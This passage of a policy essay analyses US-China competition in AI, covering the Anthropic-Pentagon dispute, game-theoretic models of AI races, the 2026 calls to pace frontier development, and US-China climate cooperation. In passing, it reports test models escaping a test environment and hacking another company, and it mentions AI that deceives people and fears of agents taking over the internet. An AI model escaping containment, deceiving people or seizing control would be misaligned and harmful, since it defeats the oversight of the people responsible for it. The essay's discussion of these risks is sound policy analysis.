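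The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks neither the Pentagon nor a company should decide. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should protect Americans' privacy by law rather than leave it to private contract negotiations. He also notes that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Her ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the government but doesn't forbid mass surveillance with AI.

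The Pentagon's new suppliers may have similar limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused from Anthropic. But the exact wording matters, and so does who decides whether a use breaks the contract.

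The dispute weakens but doesn't refute the premise that democracies restrain their use of AI. The government of the leading AI power tried to remove a ban on mass surveillance of its own citizens and, as Lin found, retaliated when a company refused. However, the company refused in public, sued the government and won in one court. Chinese developers have no comparable way to resist the police. So the United States restrains its government more than China does. But in this case much of the restraint came from a company's contract and one judge's ruling, and a different supplier might not have objected.

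### A few companies and a few officials

Only a handful of American companies can build frontier models, so a lead for democracies is in practice a lead for those companies. Amodei lists them among the threats he describes because they control large data centres and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. They could, for example, use their chatbots to manipulate customers' opinions. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to do such things, and that outsiders watch them closely.

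Citizens of a democracy are somewhat safer if several companies share the lead in AI, although several companies are harder to supervise than one. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never have "any veto power" over it. He was largely right, since the Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's systems within months. If one company had been years ahead of the rest, the government would have had a harder choice between accepting the company's terms and seizing its technology.

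Autonomous weapons could also help a government concentrate power. A would-be dictator in a democracy needs many soldiers and officials to obey, and they can refuse illegal orders. An army of autonomous drones might need only a few operators. Amodei calls this the problem of too few "fingers on the button" and proposes that branches of government other than the executive help oversee such weapons. His argument about AI and autocracy also applies to democracies, which would lose a protection that doesn't depend on their laws if repression no longer required many willing people.

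A country could also keep its lead in AI after it stops being a democracy. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in two decades that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed, but a longer lead also gives a bad government more chances to inherit it.

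The usual answer to this worry is that voters can remove a bad democratic government but not the Chinese Communist Party. That difference is real, but it would matter less if a government with very powerful AI could use surveillance and propaganda to make sure it never lost an election. This is why the case for democratic leadership includes limits on how democracies use AI at home.

### Whether a lead is safe to pursue

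Ways for democracies to stay ahead include export controls, more data centres and better protection against theft. Amodei thinks refusing to sell China chips and chipmaking machines may be the most important single step. These policies are ordinary compared with war or sabotage, and critics worry more about how a rival might respond and how rushing on both sides would affect safety.

Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejects the entente strategy for the second reason. He thinks nobody would win a race to build AI much smarter than people, because nobody knows how to control it. If he is right, the political system of the country that builds it first hardly matters.

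A single bloc's lead in AI could be dangerous even if its AI were perfectly obedient, because a country that expects to become defenceless has a reason to act while it still can. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects if they feared that rival was about to gain total dominance. Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged the United States to stay ahead, so some supporters of competition with China share this worry.

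Supporters of this argument reply that a leading coalition of democracies can offer its rivals something better than defeat. In 2024, Amodei proposed that rivals stop competing in exchange for all the benefits of AI. But China's leaders would have to trust the coalition to keep its promise after they had lost the power to enforce it, and Amodei's 2026 essay gives them little reason to. In it, he expects a dominant coalition to "contain" autocracies, and raises the possibility that people should not accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. The Chinese government would naturally see that as a threat to its survival.

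Trying to stay level with China or slightly ahead is easier to defend than trying to dominate. A modest lead still deters attack and lets democracies influence standards. It also gives rivals less reason to panic and does less damage if the leading country's own government abuses its power. The main objection is that nobody may be able to control the size of the lead, especially if AI speeds up AI research.

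An example with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Suppose a leading autocracy would have a 40% chance of seriously abusing powerful AI and a leading democracy a 10% chance. A policy that raises the chance of a democracy leading from 70% to 80% would reduce the chance of abuse by 3 percentage points (10% of the 30-point difference). If hurrying raises the chance of war or a loss of control by more than 3 points, and these are about as bad as the abuse, the policy does more harm than good. If democratic decline raises a democracy's own chance of abuse to 30%, the benefit shrinks to 1 point. The case for democracies leading is therefore stronger if their governments' power is well limited.

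### Open government and open technology

A country can have an "open" society without "open" AI, or the reverse, though supporters of democratic leadership often talk about the two together. A government is open if people can find out what it does and contest it through courts, elections and the press, while a model is open if anyone can download its weights.

The United States has a much more open government than China, but the leading American models are closed, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Users of a closed model depend on its developer, who can cut them off, as Anthropic did with companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. People who download a Chinese model avoid this dependence, but the model has censorship built in, and they can't see what data the developer used or left out.

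The Australian researchers who studied China's use of AI for repression want democracies to buy and promote AI that outsiders can inspect. In The Strategist, they propose that public bodies exclude "opaque or politically filtered models", that developers disclose hidden filters, and that the law shield people who test models from being sued. The first rule, if applied strictly, would exclude most Chinese models for their political filters and could also exclude leading American ones for their secrecy. A more practical rule might let trusted testers examine closed models without requiring developers to publish the weights. The researchers also warn that democracies could build their own online surveillance systems if they let AI companies avoid regulation in the name of competition.

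In his essay, Altman asked American companies to stop hackers from stealing their models' weights, and said he wanted developers in friendly countries to have open-source models. Companies can do both only if the models they publish are weaker than their best. The weaker the published models are, the more customers will choose a Chinese model instead, and the best American open-weight model is already about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. The Action Plan also encourages American open models, but it can't make a company give away its most valuable product.

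Open weights make power in the AI industry less concentrated without making governments more accountable. Chinese police can use DeepSeek's open models for surveillance, and people in China have no more say over this than they would if the models were closed.

### Objections from China and from countries in neither camp

The Chinese government rejects the idea that a country's political system should affect its right to develop AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says all countries have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. In practice, this means opposing export controls and coalitions like the one Amodei proposes.

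Chinese commentators add that American rules serve American interests. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, accuses Washington of using talks on AI to write global rules that would leave other nations at a permanent disadvantage, and says China only wants a fairer say. The Global Times argues that Washington is trying to prolong its advantage for as long as possible, which is close to how American supporters of export controls describe their own aim.

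One weakness of Beijing's position is that equal rights for governments do not protect people from their own government, and the Chinese state gives its citizens little say over how it uses AI. China also aims to lead the world in AI, so it objects only to who leads and on what terms. But its complaint about rules deserves an answer, because a standard that binds everyone is hard to justify if only one bloc helped to write it, even a bloc of democracies.

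Most countries belong to neither camp, and many care more about getting AI than about which power is ahead. In July 2025 the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia but also democracies such as Brazil, India and South Africa, called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Brazil and Indonesia later helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Joining didn't commit them to siding with China on anything else, and both are also markets for American companies.

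At least 40 of the 100 largest economies had bought surveillance AI from both China and the United States by 2021. Altman's claim that there is no third option does not describe how these countries behave. Governments that buy from both can switch if one supplier raises its prices or attaches political conditions. A coalition that asked them to choose would be asking them to give up that bargaining power.

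Countries outside the coalition also have reason to doubt its generosity. Amodei's strategy depends on offering AI to countries that support the coalition, yet the United States now requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Brazil and Indonesia because it fears that Chinese companies will use them. To Indonesia, this looks like a penalty for what Chinese companies might do. Guaranteed access to compute or a real vote on standards would be a more convincing offer.

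Altman's essay mentions ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of addresses, as a possible model for sharing that kind of control. The US government set up ICANN in 1998, and it is now an independent non-profit with representatives from around the world. But the US kept a formal supervisory role until 2016, and a country that wants a say over AI may not be willing to wait 18 years.

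## Whether competing for the lead makes AI less safe

Even a coalition of democracies that everyone trusted could build dangerous AI if it rushed. Testing a model and fixing its faults takes time, so a developer that skips some of this work can release its model sooner. If its rivals do the same, they all take more risk and none gets further ahead.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how quickly it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

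A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival winning. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. So overtaking is worthwhile when

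s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until the follower no longer gains by overtaking:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for teams that know each other's capabilities.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.4. Halving enmity to 0.5 has the same effect, because the follower would then get 0.2 either by overtaking (0.4 − 0.2) or by staying behind (half of 0.4). Doing both raises safety to 0.8.

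The formula therefore supports both people who want the United States to keep a large lead over China and people who want the two countries to be less hostile. But one policy can affect both the lead and the enmity. Suppose enmity starts at 0.5 and the leader doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but the follower resents how it did so and enmity rises to 1. Safety stays at 0.4. Export controls could have this effect, although nobody has a way to measure the enmity.

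Information can also make the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. In a model where two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either team's capability, including its own, and 67% when both know both. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

### What changes the result

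In the model, the first team to finish wins everything. Lawfare disputes this because knowledge about AI leaks quickly to competitors. Asia Society points out that the most popular AI model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. If second place is still worth a lot, the team that is behind has less reason to take risks.

The model also includes only disasters caused by the winner. In reality, a trailing developer could cause a disaster too, and the leader's caution would not prevent it.

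In the formula, the lead is the gap between the top two teams, whatever country they are in. The leading American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals, so a longer American lead over China would do little to relieve the pressure that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put on one another.

Later models cover longer races. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams sell products during the race, and those that skip precautions risk losing their sales if someone finds out. Suppose that two teams share a market worth 4 in each round, that precautions cost 1, and that an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast. By the paper's formula, a team competing with a careful rival earns 1 per round if it is careful too and 2.4 if it isn't. But a 60% chance of exposure reduces the unsafe team's expected earnings to 0.96, so a careful team earns slightly more, at least until a large final prize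 is within reach.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm would want to depart from) when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between.

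For example, suppose two equal firms could increase their profits by 20% a year by racing, and safety research advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the speed of safety research would reduce their profit growth to 10%. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that both firms would be better off slowing down if racing carried more than about a 10% annual risk of disaster. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a much smaller risk could be unacceptable to everyone else.

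Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The earlier finding that information is dangerous applies to a race that teams run only once, where knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to take risks. In a continuing race, that knowledge also lets them catch a cheat.

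Another model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, includes an outcome called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, evidence about AI accidents could slow China down more than export controls would.

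### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race, whereas models show what perfectly calculating players would do. In the experiment, 338 people raced in pairs. Each round, players could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

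The researchers expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. How the race was going mattered more. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, unless they had just made an unsafe move themselves.

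This gives some support to both sides. A lead may make a careful player more careful, but it also puts the other player behind, where unsafe moves are more tempting. The evidence is fairly weak, since the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

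### A lead as time for caution

Supporters of an American lead think it would give democracies time to work on safety. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have far more to study.

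On this view, the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. Amodei warned, in a passage Qian quotes, that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Anthropic argued in May 2026 that better enforcement of chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would help in discussing safety with Chinese experts.

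The limit may be less strict than Amodei suggests. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers learn from American models, methods and published research, which roughly halves the gap. If American companies held back each new model for six months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' compute would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also predicts that a slowdown in the United States would slow China.

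These estimates depend on China continuing to follow the United States. A long American slowdown would give Chinese developers more reason to do their own research, and they might be better at it than their record as followers suggests.

A bigger problem is that a lead allows time for caution only if the United States is willing to give up some of it, and nobody has said how large the lead must be before the country can slow down. Qian asked people in Washington, and no one had a clear answer. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and used it as an argument against regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

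### A lead as provocation

Max Tegmark argues in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* that if the West pursues a decisive lead, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. He calls the result a "suicide race" because he thinks neither side could control the AI it built.

Tegmark denies that developers can reach a safety level near 1 in the 2013 model, however slowly they go. If the best anyone can currently manage is 0.2, a leader that is five years ahead still has an 80% chance of disaster unless it spends those years learning how to control its AI. So Tegmark and Amodei mainly disagree about whether a year or two of research would be enough. Tegmark thought it highly unlikely that anyone would learn to control AI in time if companies kept scaling up quickly, while Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small.

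Tegmark proposes that countries develop "tool AI", which people can control, and bar AI that matches humans at every mental task from the market until its makers can show that it is safe. He compares this to the rules for jet engines, whose makers must demonstrate a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Each country would adopt such standards for its own protection, as most already do for medicines and aircraft, so the plan could start without a treaty. But a government that expects a rival to ignore the standards would still be tempted to relax its own. Also, nobody knows how to measure an AI system's failure rate the way engineers can measure an engine's.

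Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, questions whether China was racing at all. In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He thinks the real race to build AI that matches humans is mainly between American companies, some of which benefit from the story through investment and lighter regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may still feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. It adds that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

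Events since then only partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. Beijing has discouraged purchases of those chips, but China's leading developers are clearly competing at the frontier. They may have wanted to compete regardless of what Americans said about them. Showing that American rhetoric provoked them would require evidence that Chinese officials or companies changed their plans in response.

There is better evidence that the story affects American law, or at least the arguments about it. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt the United States in the race with China. Lawfare reports that supporters of a ban on state AI laws ran advertisements saying "we can’t let China get the upper hand". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that senators from both parties talk about beating China, and argues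 that this way of thinking has weakened safety rules at home.

Amodei accepted part of this argument in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, where he said that people who opposed AI safety laws because China would "just jump ahead" were "absolutely correct". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued the opposite in late 2025, saying that safety rules cost far too little to use up the American lead in compute. The effect depends on the rule, since publishing a safety plan costs very little but a six-month delay could cost a company a large part of its sales.

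### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask for a pause. They said no company or country had that ability, because each was under pressure not to slow down alone.

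The version on the statement's website has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing AI.

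Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up AI research, and he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other steps need rivals or governments to take part, and companies that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude.

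The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, but Trump dismissed it, calling the fears "a hoax" and saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also claimed that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI.

Sacks raised a more substantial objection when he wrote that companies that found their unreleased models frightening should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else’s permission". Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies* quotes him accusing them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. He also pointed out that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful.

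Sacks is right that a company can test its own models for longer without anyone's permission. But this doesn't answer the employees' worry that if one company slows down alone, it will lose customers to one that doesn't. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and no company could pay for the harm from a large enough disaster. He is reasonable to suspect a cartel, since an agreement to slow down would protect the companies already in front.

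Beijing did not offer to slow down either. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The essay had asked for China's cooperation and for continued limits on its chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the broadcaster that, from Beijing's perspective, it was unclear what cooperation on those terms would look like.

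*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts China's leaders, who call for international rules on AI, with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But it is much easier for a government to call for rules than to slow its own companies.

By November the White House had published an accord recommending steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, as he noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He now asked for laws that would require testing and limit how far AI could automate its own improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is ahead, but admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in response that a company that races to set a good example encourages others to copy the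 racing too.

### Whether companies have shortened their testing

The best-known evidence that testing has become shorter is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week to check its o3 model. A tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. That month, it also said in a new version of its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

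That clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to affect its precautions, but not that it ever used the clause. The shorter testing is also hard to interpret, because a week of automated tests may find more faults than a month of manual ones. And it is unclear how much of the hurry was due to China. DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier, but OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and other American companies.

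The escape in July 2026 is weaker evidence that competition makes AI less safe. It happened during a test of the models' hacking ability, so testing can itself be dangerous, but nobody appears to have shown that the test was unsafe because OpenAI was in a hurry.

Some companies say they have resisted the pressure. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, but says it doesn't always. Embedded evaluators could help show whether companies resist the pressure if they recorded how long each model's tests lasted, what the tests found and which faults the company fixed before release. If testing were regularly shorter in the weeks after a rival's launch, competition would be the likely reason. A longer lead over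 China could relieve that pressure only if the rivals were Chinese.

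## Cooperating on climate technology while competing on AI

Many people who want the United States to compete hard with China on AI also want the two countries to cooperate on climate change. They propose competing where one country's gain threatens the other's security, and cooperating where failure would hurt both. Better Chinese AI models might help China's armed forces, whereas Americans also benefit when Chinese solar panels improve, because better panels reduce warming.

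The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) urged the United States in 2021 to stay ahead in AI. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* also recommended a regular high-level dialogue with China to choose areas of emerging technology, including AI, where the two countries could cooperate on problems such as climate change and disaster relief.

President Biden's administration adopted a similar policy. In October 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it a "dual-track approach", according to Jewish Insider's *U.S. National Security Strategy calls for global cooperation, including in Mideast* (2022). The United States would work with any country, including its rivals, on shared challenges while drawing closer to other democracies. The administration introduced its export controls on advanced chips in the same month.

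### Keeping issues apart or linking them

This policy depends on compartmentalisation, which means continuing to cooperate on one issue whatever happens on others. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, wanted climate change to be a "standalone issue", according to The China Project's *Beijing rejects idea of climate as ‘standalone issue’ in U.S.-China relations* (2021). The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021* (2021) quotes him as saying that none of America's other disputes with China would be "traded for anything that has to do with climate".

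The Chinese government preferred issue linkage, in which one side's conduct on an issue depends on the other side's conduct on a different one. In September 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry that if climate cooperation was an oasis surrounded by deserts, it would sooner or later become desert too, according to the official account printed in China Daily (2021). Wang has also said that the United States should not undermine China's core interests and then expect China to "cooperate unconditionally", according to Asia News Network's *US unveils security plan that mainly targets China*.

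A simple game shows when each approach works better. Suppose that two countries decide every year whether to keep a climate agreement and whether to keep an AI agreement. These are invented payoffs for each country:

| Agreement | Both cooperate | Both cheat | Cheating on a partner that cooperates | Cooperating with a partner that cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| AI | 3 | 1 | 9 | −4 |

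A country can gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than on a climate technology agreement, because secretly racing ahead on AI might give it a military advantage. If the countries played the game only once, both would cheat on both agreements, since each does better by cheating whatever the other does.

Playing every year changes this. Suppose that once a country cheats, its partner never cooperates with it again. The cheater then gains once and loses something every year afterwards. Let δ, the weight on the future, be the value of a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now, on a scale from 0 to 1. Losing 1 every year from next year on costs δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore lasts if

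one-time gain from cheating ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × yearly loss

On climate, the gain is 2 (5 − 3) and the yearly loss is also 2 (3 − 1), so δ has to be at least 0.5. On AI, the gain is 6 and the yearly loss is 2, so δ has to be at least 0.75.

Now suppose that the countries link the agreements, so that cheating on either one ends both. A country that cheats at all will then cheat on both, because it has nothing more to lose. It gains 8 and loses 4 a year, so δ has to be at least 0.67. The table shows what happens at different weights, with each country's total yearly payoff in brackets:

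| Weight on the future | Agreements kept apart | Agreements linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Both last (6) | Both last (6) |
| 0.7 | Only climate lasts (4) | Both last (6) |
| 0.6 | Only climate lasts (4) | Neither lasts (2) |
| 0.4 | Neither lasts (2) | Neither lasts (2) |

At 0.7, the countries value climate cooperation enough that the threat of losing it also stops them cheating on AI. At 0.6, that threat is too weak, and the temptation to cheat on AI destroys the climate agreement as well. The climate agreement collapses this way only if linkage is all or nothing. Two governments that saw the danger could sign just the climate agreement, unless one of them insisted on both.

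The weight a government puts on the future also depends on whether it expects the other side to stay in the agreement. If it values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, but sees a one-in-three chance that an election will end the agreement anyway, its effective weight is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6.

The −4 doesn't affect these thresholds, but it matters when governments distrust each other. Suppose a government with a weight of 0.8 suspects its partner of planning to cheat from the start. By the same arithmetic, it should risk a separate climate agreement if it sees at least a 14% chance that the partner is sincere. For a separate AI agreement, the chance should be at least 71%. So it can make sense for governments that barely trust each other to start with climate.

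Economists have reached similar conclusions with more general models. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, describes linkage as "reallocating slack enforcement power" from one issue to another. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, finds that if two issues are independent, linkage strengthens cooperation on one but weakens it on the other. Limão also cites a laboratory experiment on companies competing in two markets, in which linkage increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

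Limão shows that linking two issues can improve cooperation on both if a country gains less from cheating on both at once than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. The opposite may be true of climate and AI, because a country that breaks its climate promises can burn more coal and gas, which gives its data centres more power and makes cheating on AI more rewarding. When issues reinforce each other like this, Spagnolo suggests leaving them to separate, independent agencies.

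The countries in the game are identical, but real countries want different things. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* explains that if one country gains from cooperation on one issue and its partner gains from cooperation on another, linking the two issues can make a deal worthwhile for both. For example, China might offer battery technology in return for American chips. Supporters of the dual-track approach would reject that deal because they want to keep chips out of any bargain.

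Linking climate to trade is more popular. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found significant support for economic sanctions against polluters, but little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. However, *Effective Climate Clubs Require Ambition, Leverage, and Insulation* argues that such sanctions work only if the countries imposing them have ambitious climate policies and a lot of economic power over the countries they want to change. The US government does not currently have ambitious climate policies.

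### The Clean Energy Research Center

The two governments tried joint research before they competed much over AI. Their presidents set up the US-China Clean Energy Research Center in November 2009, and projects on cleaner coal, vehicles and energy-efficient buildings began in 2011. The center planned to spend $150 million over five years, according to its annual report. The two countries contributed equally, and half the money came from companies and other partners. Each government paid its own researchers.

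The best evaluation is *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016) by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor. It found that the Department of Energy had committed $47.5 million to the center by 2015, and that all US agencies together had committed about $97 million to clean energy cooperation with China over eight years. Americans invested $44.1 billion in renewable energy in 2015 alone, so nobody should have expected these programmes to have much effect on emissions.

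By the end of 2015, the center had supported 1,124 researchers in both countries and produced 26 patent applications and 15 products, including software that helps buildings save energy. The auditors couldn't judge whether this was a good result because the department had set no targets. It is also unclear how many of the products American researchers would have developed without Chinese partners.

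Individual projects show more clearly what cooperation added. Testing a battery means discharging it repeatedly, which can take years. American and Chinese vehicle researchers saved months of work by sharing their test data. Another team used data from a Chinese power plant that captures carbon dioxide to model the same system in an American plant. It found that capture could cost significantly less than previously estimated.

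The main worry in Washington was that Chinese partners would steal American technology. Each research area therefore had a Technology Management Plan, which set out who would own new inventions. All participants had to agree to it before work began, and both governments endorsed it. The plan also required partners to negotiate in good faith over non-exclusive licences, which let an owner license an invention to several companies. When a Chinese company demanded an exclusive licence, an American participant used the plan to get a non-exclusive one.

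Eight of the 12 participating organisations that discussed the subject with GAO found the plan helpful, but American participants shared technology they had developed outside the center in only 3 of more than 80 projects. The center's researchers drafted their first joint US-China intellectual property agreement in 2017, according to CERC-BEE's *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017). It covered a tool for checking how much energy buildings use, which had few secrets to protect because it was open source. The center showed that rivals can share measurements safely, but it did little to test whether they can share valuable technology.

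Another American programme used cooperation to promote exports. GAO counted 24 projects, such as studies of whether American equipment would work in China, and linked them to about $230 million in exports. Nearly $135 million of that was linked to a single study. For completed projects, each dollar of funding was associated with about $36 in exports, roughly half the funding agency's worldwide average of $74. Some of these exports might have happened without the programme.

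Diplomacy may have achieved more than research. In November 2014 the US and Chinese presidents jointly announced national climate targets, and a year later more than 190 countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Wang and Bland (2024), in *A Look Back at 30 Years of US-China Climate Cooperation*, argue that the presidents' joint statements pushed China to promise more and to accept checks on its progress. But they say China was already trying to reduce air pollution, which made the promises easier to make.

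### The suspension of 2022

China announced eight countermeasures on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and illegal migration. The last item in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022) suspended talks on climate change. In *China suspends climate talks with US*, Hou (2022) quoted a Chinese climate expert who said the visit had damaged the trust that any cooperation depends on.

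This was linkage, but it differed from the game in two ways. First, the punishment was for something outside climate and AI, and the United States had broken no agreement on either. Second, a punishment deters only if the people who would suffer from it can prevent the offence, and this one fell partly on people who couldn't. Biden couldn't forbid the speaker to travel, and the diplomats who lost their talks had nothing to do with the trip.

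Kerry was back in Beijing for talks by July 2023. Wang told him again that climate cooperation depended on the state of the whole relationship, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation, John Kerry says* (2023). China had stopped climate talks over Taiwan, but it resumed them while the American chip controls of October 2022 were still in force. It therefore kept climate and AI at least partly separate, though the controls may have delayed the talks.

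The main result was the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023), by Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua. The two governments set up a working group, supported the goal of tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, and said their next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases. They also aimed for at least five large carbon-capture projects in each country by 2030. Much of the statement describes what the countries "intend" or "aim" to do, and it sets no penalty for failure.

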